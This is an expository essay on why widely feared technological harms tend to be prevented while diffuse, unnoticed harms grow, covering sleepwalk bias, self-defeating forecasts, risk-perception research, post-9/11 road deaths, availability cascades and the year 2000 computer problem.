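# Why feared harms of new technology are often prevented and unnoticed ones are not

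## Two opposite errors in forecasting a technology's harms

Forecasting the harms of a new technology means estimating what damage it will do, and how likely that damage is, before most of the evidence is available. Regulators do this when they license a reactor, insurers when they set a premium, and scientists when they warn the public. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of harm can affect the outcome, because people who hear it can act to change how much harm follows.

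Forecasters can make two opposite errors about a technology's harms. One is to expect the disaster that everyone fears, forgetting that people work to prevent what they fear. The other is to expect no harm where nobody is worried. People don't try to prevent a harm that doesn't worry them, so it can grow until the damage is too large to overlook.

The harms that frighten people tend to be *salient*, meaning sudden, easy to picture and traceable to their cause, like an explosion at a reactor. Salient harms often evoke what risk researchers call *dread*, the feeling people have about harms they see as catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable. A *diffuse harm* is spread thinly over many people or years, or works through a complex chain of causes, so no single event reveals it. For example, a pollutant might slightly shorten several million lives.

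Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, warn against overlooking diffuse harms when human survival is at stake. They think it unhelpful to concentrate on explosive catastrophes that could kill everyone at once, because slower or more indirect paths to extinction are just as deadly and potentially more likely. According to the newsletter report *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci similarly argued at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that people are focusing on the wrong AI nightmares. The argument is plausible but harder to test than it looks.

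### What a quiet outcome can mean

The obvious test is to look back over past dangers and sort them by whether people widely feared them and whether the harm occurred.

| | The harm occurred | The harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely feared** | Prevention failed, or came too late | Averted harm, false alarm or luck |
| **Not widely feared** | Missed harm | No danger, or luck |

The top right cell is hard to interpret because it contains both averted harms and false alarms. An *averted harm* is a real danger that did not materialise because people acted against it. A *false alarm* is a danger that people acted against but that would have been absent or minor anyway. In both cases, the record shows warnings and heavy spending, followed by little harm. Someone who reads the whole cell as averted harms will conclude that societies are good at prevention and that forecasters should expect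 more of it, while someone who reads it as false alarms will conclude that the forecasters were hysterical. Successful prevention pushes people towards the second reading because it makes the danger look as if it had never been serious (the *preparedness paradox*).

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes the same difficulty in elections. In these markets, traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. Suppose a market gives candidate A an 85% chance and candidate B wins. The market may have been wrong, or the 85% may itself have made A's supporters complacent and driven B's to the polls. Separating the error from the reaction, according to the paper, "requires a counterfactual that does not exist in observational data". With a feared technology, too, nobody can observe what would have happened if no one had prepared. A count of disasters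 that never happened can't show whether preparation prevented them, but detailed case evidence can help, for instance where one country prepared much less than another, or where investigators found the fault that would have done the damage.

The bottom left cell holds the *missed harm*, a real danger that met no adequate response until the damage was done. A danger that people feared can also end up here if the fear led to very little action. Some missed harms are wrongly left out of this cell, because a diffuse harm that nobody has noticed yet looks like a case where nothing happened.

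The four cells do not account for the downsides of prevention. *Over-prevention* is precaution whose downsides, in money, lives or lost benefits, outweigh the harm it prevents. A false alarm usually involves some over-prevention, but an averted harm can too, so showing that a danger was real does not show that the response was sensible.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Stefan Schubert named the error about feared disasters *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee. His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a bloody revolution, various predictions of environmental disaster and exhausted resources, and the year 2000 computer problem. He thinks most or all of these could have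 ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

Schubert proposes two causes. One is that extending a trend, such as rising pollution, is easier than working out how people will react to it. Predicting the reaction requires some theory of what voters, companies and inventors will do.

The other cause is confusing predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people act. "This city will be under water by 2050" could be either. Speakers often switch between the two without noticing, and a warning treated as a prediction is too pessimistic.

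Speakers may also have a motive for the slide. Everyone knows that somebody will act, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" describes a case that no one expects, and it moves few people. A flat prediction of disaster moves more, and Schubert suggests that this might be why people make such predictions. The result is a *self-defeating forecast*, which leads people who believe it to take actions that make it false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on his post, describes this pattern in climate science, where researchers often sound more dire in the popular media than in their papers. The essay attributes this to a worry that publicly allowing for action would defuse the alarm that drives it. This is a guess, and the essay offers no evidence from the scientists themselves.

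Schubert calls the bias a *pro tanto* reason to be somewhat less worried about threats to human survival, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it. People who study such threats have thought about them a lot, and may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also thinks it would be dangerous to relax because of the bias. Optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too, since fewer people will deal with a problem if everyone hears that somebody will.

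Commenters replied with disasters that people failed to avoid. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis of 1914 and still failed to stop the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, after many of its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, but it had too few lifeboats and the crew did not fill the ones it had. Before 2008, traders took risks believing that the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

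Schubert answered that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens. His claim is that, on average, people predict it more often than it occurs. That is a fair reply to a list of disasters, but it works less well against the commenter's accounts of 1914 and 2008, which were meant to show that people had counted on someone to act and nobody did so effectively.

Another commenter brought up the cartoonist Scott Adams, who holds that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming, citing food shortages, nuclear war and the end of oil. Schubert distanced himself from this much stronger claim. A third participant asked how many of the disasters on such lists had really been on their way, which is the same problem as in the top right cell. Someone else pointed out that settling the matter would require a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, which is hard to assemble.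 Nobody in the thread had one, so the post's case for sleepwalk bias rests on a few remembered examples.

In April 2016 Schubert added some conditions under which he would expect people to sleepwalk after all:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether it will come, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it (he mentions the financial crisis).
- People can observe it, but it is not salient enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters (climate change).
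- Conflict gets in the way, or free riding, where each party leaves the cost of prevention to the others.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

A diffuse harm is, almost by definition, hard to observe and not salient. Schubert also guesses that forecasters predict roughly the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere, while the true amount differs a great deal from case to case. If he is right, this one habit leads them to give people too little credit for reacting to visible dangers and too much for reacting to hidden ones. He thinks the first mistake is more common, but again gives no count.

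### A worked example

A small model shows how people's reactions can reverse the ranking of two dangers. Let f be the published probability of a harm, and h(f) the probability that results once people have reacted to the forecast:

h(f) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8f)

The 0.6 is the danger if nobody reacts, and 0.8f is the share of that danger the reaction removes. Effort rises in proportion to the published forecast, and even the greatest effort removes only 80% of the danger. The numbers are invented, but the relationship seems reasonable for a harm that people can reduce.

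| Published forecast, f | Resulting probability, h(f) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 41% | 41% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 100% | 12% |

Two technologies might each have a 60% chance of causing a disaster if left alone. One threatens a salient harm, which forecasters put at 60%. The reaction to that forecast removes 48% of the danger, leaving a chance of about 31% (0.6 × 0.52). The other threatens a diffuse harm, which forecasters put at 5%. The reaction removes only 4% of the danger, leaving a chance of about 58% (0.6 × 0.96). The salient harm is therefore just over half as likely as the diffuse one, although the published forecasts made it twelve times as likely.

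The diffuse harm could end up more likely than the harm everyone was worried about even if it started out less likely. If its chance without any reaction were 33% and forecasters still put it at 5%, its final chance would be about 32%, slightly higher than that of the feared harm.

The model also gives some idea of how often luck explains the outcomes in the top right cell. Over 100 repetitions of the feared case, the disaster fails to happen about 69 times. In 40 of those it would have failed to happen anyway, and the reaction prevents it in the other 29, assuming that the reaction never causes a disaster of its own. So even when the model makes the danger severe, luck accounts for most of the cases without a disaster, and someone living through one can't tell whether it was luck or the reaction.

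An honest forecaster has to account for how people respond to the forecast. In this example, a disaster has a 60% probability if nobody is warned, and publishing a forecast f reduces that probability by a fraction 0.8f because people take precautions. Publishing 60% therefore lowers the probability to 31.2%, while publishing 31% prompts fewer precautions and leaves it at 45%. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 40.5%, the solution to f = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8f), but publishing it leaves the probability of disaster over nine percentage points higher than publishing 60% would.

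The model does not justify always exaggerating forecasts. It leaves out the resources that prevention uses, so its best strategy is to publish a forecast of 100% for every harm, which in practice would lead to too much prevention. It also holds trust constant, whereas an audience that catches a forecaster inflating the figures will presumably discount the next forecast. And it assumes that diffuse harms are as easy to reduce as salient ones once people try, which may be too optimistic.

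### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

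For a single quantity, the proof can be shown on a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. A forecast is correct where the reaction curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. When the published forecast is 0%, the resulting probability cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 100%, the probability cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. In the worked example, the curve starts at 60%, ends at 12% and crosses the diagonal at about 41%. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends the result to any number of quantities forecast at once. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the sufficient conditions,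 which are that the variables are bounded and the functions linking them are continuous.

A correct forecast can exist even when a forecaster cannot reach it by repeatedly adjusting for the public's reaction. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) say that it is a misunderstanding of their theorem to read it as describing this process of adjustment. The process does succeed in the worked example, where the forecast goes from 60% to 31%, 45%, 38% and eventually settles at 40.5%. But suppose people barely react to forecasts below 35%, make every possible effort above 45%, and switch steeply in between. A forecaster who starts at 60% sees a result of 12%, publishes that, sees 60%, and alternates between the two forever. The curve still crosses the diagonal at about 39%, so a forecast of about 39% would be correct.

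To find the correct forecast directly, the forecaster has to know the curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera considers this a stringent requirement. If the public in the worked example reacted only half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 48%, and a forecaster who published 41% would see a result of 50%. Palacio-Vera's own model avoids the problem when enough people act against what they expect others to do, for instance by contributing only when they think a common resource is in peril. If these people correct only part of their error each time, the outcome settles at the predicted level even though the forecaster does not know how many believed the prediction. But this takes repeated rounds, and with a disaster there may be only one.

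The continuity condition has drawn objections too. In a 1998 letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, John Barrow of the University of Sussex argued that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about forecasts that name a single outcome, because if people always do the opposite of what a forecaster announces, no announcement is correct. The theorem still applies to many forecasts that give a probability, since a probability can vary smoothly even when the event is all or nothing. But it does not apply when the reaction jumps, as when a government bans a technology as soon as the published risk passes 50%. There may then be no published probability that matches the resulting one. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) claims only that at least one correct prediction conceptually exists in most self-defeating cases.

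Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people trade under uncertainty. He showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. It is unclear how far this result applies to technological harms, but it gives reason to doubt that better-informed forecasters can always rely on the crossing point.

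The most recent result gives more reason for optimism about accuracy and less about its value. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, as long as the outcome is bounded. However, the forecasts may have to be random. In his example, the event's true probability is one percentage point above any published forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who announces 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half is right on average.

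These forecasts are also close to worthless. The event happens about half the time and the forecaster always gives it a probability of about half, so the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this set-up. Always forecasting 0% would have lowered the probability to 1% and the average squared error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecast has to steer events as well as match them. He measures lost predictability and the worked example measures extra harm, but the lesson is similar. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) identifies the reverse problem, in which people act on an accurate model and cause harm that confirms its predictions.

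Perdomo's method also relies on past cases, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of times the forecaster has published a prediction and observed the result. That suits a hospital predicting heart disease among thousands of patients, but a technology that arrives once provides only one case.

### Conditional forecasts

Several of these writers favour replacing the single number with a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each response. In the worked example, it would read "60% if nobody acts, 12% if people do everything they can". Publishing the forecast does not falsify it, because people's reaction is already among the conditions. This format also keeps the warning separate from the prediction, and the difference between the two figures shows how much action would reduce the risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes temperature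 forecasts of this kind, one for each emissions scenario. One commenter on Schubert's post argued that Malthus had also made a conditional forecast, of hunger if population grew without limit, and that later readers dropped the condition.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so any forecast that gives a single number is wrong. The conditional forecast "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do. They also prove that this remedy is guaranteed to work when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names.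 A forecast of "60% if the government does nothing" doesn't meet this condition if companies read it and fix the problem themselves.

Conditional forecasts might also clear up some disagreements. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that estimates of AI risk vary so widely partly because people make different unstated assumptions about how society will respond, with some expecting strict regulation and heavy spending on safety and others expecting neither. Two people could then agree on every conditional probability and still publish very different overall estimates.

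Once people have acted, a forecast such as "60% if nobody acts" can't be checked, so a forecaster who made the number up looks the same as one who got it right. Boeken and colleagues show that this can reward dishonesty. Suppose a decision-maker must choose between two policies, with a 50% chance of success under policy A and 25% under policy B, and picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. The forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between forecast and result. An honest forecaster sends the decision-maker to A and can expect a penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely rates A at 20% sends the decision-maker to B, where the result is easier to predict, and can expect a penalty of about 0.19. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries A. One remedy they propose is to tie most of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which at least removes the incentive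 to recommend the worse policy.

Conditional forecasts don't help with a harm that nobody has thought of, because forecasters must name an outcome before they can estimate its probability, and name the responses before they can condition on them. In the worked example, making no forecast has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero, and leaves the full 60%. Liu and colleagues start instead with a typology of vulnerabilities and exposures. This may catch some of these cases, since people can notice that a society depends heavily on something fragile before they know what will break it.

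## What makes a harm frightening

The worked example assumed that people take precautions in proportion to the published probability of a harm. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested what frightens people and found that probability explains only part of their fear.

### Dread and the unknown

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, such as nuclear power, skiing and food colouring. Participants judged how risky or how beneficial each was, and how much safer it would have to become to be acceptable. They also rated each on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, and whether it kills people singly or in large numbers.

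Many of these scores rose and fell together. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind a set of correlations, reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions, dread and *unknown risk*. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, take effect slowly, and are unfamiliar to scientists or to the people exposed. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the study decades later, reports that perceived risk in the original correlated significantly with only two of the nine characteristics, dread and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. The correlation between perceived risk and newness was 0.05.

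*Rating the Risks* (1979) compared how three groups of laypeople and 15 professional risk assessors rated the same 30 items. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, members of a community-service club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts were more worried than the laypeople about X-rays, surgery and swimming. Their ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to equate risk with the death toll. Laypeople's ratings followed deaths only moderately. Dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the League and student ratings almost perfectly.

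Ignorance explains little of this gap. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that when laypeople are asked to estimate annual deaths, their figures are fairly close to the technical estimates. But they count other things as part of risk, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. The review also found that the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want it regulated. The argument that feared harms are often prevented depends on this link, because fear leads to prevention only if people also want something done.

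Fox-Glassman and Weber put the original questions to 75 Americans online in 2013. The risk ranking of the 30 items had barely changed since 1978 (the correlation was 0.83), and the same two factors appeared, with dread now accounting for 37% of the variation in scores instead of 21%. In 1978, the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two halves of the sample. This link did not replicate in 2013, when the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but on average considered that risk about acceptable. Only 33 of them rated risk, so this is weak evidence against the link, but the evidence on what frightens people is clearly stronger than the evidence on what they want done about it.

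Which hazards people group together also depends on the method used. When people compare hazards directly, they group homicide with war and terrorism, although homicide scores quite differently from those two when people rate each hazard on a researcher's list of characteristics. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people have no single mental map of hazards.

### Invisible hazards can be frightening too

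Some slow, invisible hazards frighten people and others don't. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) mention the theory that people dread nuclear power because radiation contaminates invisibly and irreversibly. But X-rays also involve invisible radiation, with risks the paper describes as similar, and people don't dread them and often underestimate the danger. Slovic and his colleagues suspect that people dread nuclear power more because they associate it with nuclear weapons.

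The 2013 ratings show that invisibility alone does little to determine how risky people think something is. In this table, characteristics are rated from 1 to 7, while perceived risk scores start at 10, the score for whatever a participant thought least risky.

| | Perceived risk | Delayed effects | Exposed people don't know the risk | Kills many at once | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
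| Smoking | 56 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| X-rays | 20 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Food preservatives | 17 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

All five have fairly delayed effects, yet their perceived risk varies almost fourfold. Nuclear power stands out for the dread it arouses and the number of people an accident might kill. Smoking harms people slowly and one at a time and arouses little dread, but participants still rated it among the riskiest items, probably because they had heard about its dangers for decades. So a diffuse harm can seem serious once people know about it, although participants also judged the current risk of smoking roughly acceptable.

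Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk fell with a hazard's score on the unknown factor about as much as it rose with its dread score. Newer hazards, however, seemed riskier when the other characteristics were held constant. These separate effects are uncertain because the characteristics overlap heavily and the study covered only 30 items. Still, invisibility alone doesn't seem to explain why people neglect diffuse harms. Neglect seems more likely when a hazard is also routine, kills people one at a time and has no frightening associations.

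### Which deaths people think are common

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) showed 111 students and 77 League of Women Voters members 106 pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by how many times. Participants were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

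The usual explanation is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers provide many examples of dramatic deaths. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of deaths also closely followed the coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. But this could be because editors print what readers already think is important.

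This explanation became a textbook example, but it has held up badly. The original researchers never ran a statistical test of whether people overestimated dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran one on their data and on two later data sets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. Media coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three, but people's estimates showed a reliable bias towards them only in the original American data. The combined data were more consistent with no such bias. His further analyses suggest that people rely more on cases among people they know than on the news. Pachur compared only the rank order of the causes, which can miss finer distortions, so some bias may remain.

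If he is right, people may neglect an undramatic hazard even when they know roughly how many people it kills. That fits the psychometric studies, in which laypeople could estimate deaths reasonably well but still rated risk by dread. Publishing better statistics might then do less to correct the neglect than one would hope.

In these studies the researchers supplied the list of dangers, but a missed harm may be one that nobody has listed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment closer to that case, in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each would cause. Students who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, which should have raised "all other problems" to about 47, but the estimate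 only doubled. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car less likely to fail at all. Leaving a danger off a list can therefore make the whole system look safer, even to experts.

### Emotion and small probabilities

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a $20 loss, the median answers were $1 and $18. The higher probability greatly increased what people would pay to avoid losing money but had little effect on what they would pay to avoid a shock.

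When an outcome is frightening, people may ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this *probability neglect*. In a 2002 article of that name, he reports asking law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks. Sunstein argues that the public may demand costly protection against a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is, and that governments may give in.

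Later experiments have reproduced the basic result, but researchers disagree about the cause. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The affect gap in risky choice*, found that people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects than between equivalent sums of money. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, think the difference may have more to do with money than with emotion. People can multiply $20 by a probability, but a shock has no number to multiply. If so, people might neglect the probability of even a dull harm if nobody has put a price on it.

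### Experience and near misses

Whether people overreact to a rare danger also depends on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds, while the others had to learn them by pressing buttons on a screen and watching the results, as often as they liked, before making a choice that counted.

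One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which are nearly equal on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of students who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who learned by trying the options. Students in the second group typically tried each option only seven or eight times, which left a better than 40% chance of never seeing the large loss.

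This effect has replicated well. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed it. They found that it arose mainly because people stopped sampling too early, though some of it remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability would predict.

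Weber applied the finding to climate change in a 2006 article subtitled *Why global warming does not scare us (yet)*. Most people know the weather from their own experience, which has included few climate disasters, while climate scientists work from models and long records. She argues that this difference helps explain why the scientists are more alarmed. Her extension of the laboratory result is plausible, though choosing between two buttons is very different from voting on energy policy.

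*Facts vs. Fears* gives the odds of a fatal car accident in the United States at the time as about one in 3.5 million trips, so almost every trip made a seat belt seem unnecessary. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. In a pilot study, people liked seat belts more when they considered these lifetime figures.

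Experience misleads people further when they count a lucky escape as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants evaluated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions. In another task, people who knew that earlier missions had survived a hazard were more willing to run the same risk.

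With Matthew Cronin, the two researchers later found that the effect depends on what people notice about the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. When nobody fears a harm, several near misses may therefore only make it seem safer.

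### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for the effects of dread outside the laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some presumably drove instead. Driving is more dangerous per mile than flying, so he expected extra deaths on the roads.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. It estimated 353 extra deaths, more than the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths. It also showed that air travel had fallen and highway traffic had risen over the same period.

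The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. A five-year average is a crude substitute, and better controls change the estimate. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), the economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon allowed for factors such as weather and estimated about 2,300 extra deaths. They also pointed out that new security checks made flying less convenient, so some people may have switched to driving for convenience rather than out of fear.

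Jenny Su and colleagues found in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009) that the rise in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks. They attributed it to stress and impaired driving instead of a nationwide move from planes to cars. In *9/11, Act II* (2012), Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied by comparing individual states. Driving had increased more in states that were close to New York or had extensive highways, and the states with larger increases had more extra deaths. This supports the view that some people switched from planes to cars, but it doesn't rule out stress as a cause of the crashes.

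The pattern is not universal either. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Alejandro López-Rousseau found in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) that Spaniards took fewer trains, but road traffic and fatal crashes did not increase. The American deaths are still good evidence that avoiding a dreaded risk can create a countervailing risk, a new or larger risk caused by the precaution itself, though the exact number of deaths is much less certain. If Gigerenzer is right, the extra deaths were also a diffuse harm, scattered over so many ordinary crashes that only a statistical comparison could find them.

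### How fear becomes regulation

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, often students, making quick choices with little at stake. Governments employ statisticians, listen to the industries that would pay for a regulation, and take years to decide. This could weaken the biases or make them worse, and laboratory experiments can't show which. The experts' risk ratings in *Rating the Risks* followed death tolls, so an agency run by similar experts might ignore public dread. But officials also want to keep their jobs, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has tended to follow public concern more closely than its own experts' ranking of risks. Officials also learn about most hazards from written reports. If Hertwig's experimental results apply to them, they would overweight rare disasters that the public, going by experience, underweights.

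The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader objection to the psychometric studies. They argued that the studies ignore the social processes that decide which risks a society fears. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Sunstein describe one such process. An *availability cascade* is a chain reaction in which public discussion makes a danger easier to imagine, which makes it seem more likely and produces more discussion. It typically develops like this:

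1. An accident, a study or a frightening story draws attention to a danger.
2. People who know little about it take other people's concern as evidence that the danger is real. This is the informational part of the cascade. Ten worried neighbours look like ten pieces of evidence, even if nine of them are worried only because of the first.
3. People who have doubts keep quiet or join in, because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. This is the reputational part, and it can make agreement look much wider than it is.
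4. Campaigners, journalists and politicians with something to gain keep the story going. Kuran and Sunstein call them *availability entrepreneurs*.
5. Voters demand action, and legislators provide it, sometimes while privately doubting that the danger justifies the cost.

An accident can have large effects without killing anyone. Slovic and colleagues suggest that an accident also matters for what it reveals about future trouble. They cite the Three Mile Island reactor accident, which caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the whole nuclear industry. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) start from the same puzzle of why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects.

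Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are the toxic waste buried at Love Canal in New York State, the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, and the crash of TWA Flight 800. They think each led to demands for expensive action against an exaggerated risk. They chose these cases as examples of overreaction, so the cases can't show how often cascades produce false alarms. Cascades work the same way when the danger is real. For example, campaigners drew attention and money to AIDS after years in which many people thought the disease had received too little of either.

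Scholars also disagree about whether following public fear is a mistake. Kuran and Sunstein want expert bodies to compare risks and check proposed regulations against the expected costs. Slovic gives more weight to the public's priorities, since people may reasonably care about how they die and who bears the risk, as well as how many die. In his view, spending more per life saved on a dreaded hazard isn't necessarily over-prevention.

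A diffuse harm rarely starts a cascade because there is usually no single event for journalists to report and no victim who can say with confidence what caused the illness. Anyone who raises the alarm has little evidence and may look like a crank. The informational part of the cascade can then work in reverse, with people taking each other's calm as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

Love Canal is a partial exception to the tendency of diffuse harms to cause little alarm. The chemicals had been in the ground for decades, and it was hard to establish which illnesses they had caused. The danger became a national issue once people associated it with a named place and with frightened families living next to the dump. A diffuse harm can start a cascade of public alarm if something makes it conspicuous, but how long that takes may have little to do with how much damage it is doing.

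## The year 2000 computer problem

For decades, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1985 became 85. After 31 December 1999 the stored year would be 00, and many programs would treat that as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. The same error could make interest payments wrong, and monitoring software might stop working because it appeared to have expired. The programmers either didn't think about the end of the century or assumed that nobody would still be running their code by then.

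An article in The Conversation describes the main repairs. The best was to store all four digits of the year. Where there was no room for four digits, a program could treat 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999, which postponed the problem by half a century. Some devices had the fault in their hardware, and their owners had to replace the hardware.

The year 2000 problem, also called the Y2K bug, was unusually easy to fear. Everyone knew the date it would strike, and anyone could understand the cause. Every system had an owner people could name and sue if it failed. Much of the fear was about embedded systems, the chips inside machines such as lifts and aircraft. People also worried that one failure would set off others, taking down power grids, telephone networks and banks on the same night.

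### Warnings, spending and outcome

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, traces how concern about the bug grew. It had circulated as folklore among computing enthusiasts since the 1980s, but politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s. In 1997 a British government agency, Action 2000, received £70 million to train small and medium-sized businesses. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate US federal agencies, and the council urged the country's 23 million small businesses to prepare. Australia ran a similar programme.

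Other countries did much less. Italy's official body first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European and poorer countries almost entirely ignored it.

By the end of 1999, officials in English-speaking countries believed they had largely fixed their own systems but worried about other countries' systems. In November the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The US and Australian governments announced plans to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly carried them out.

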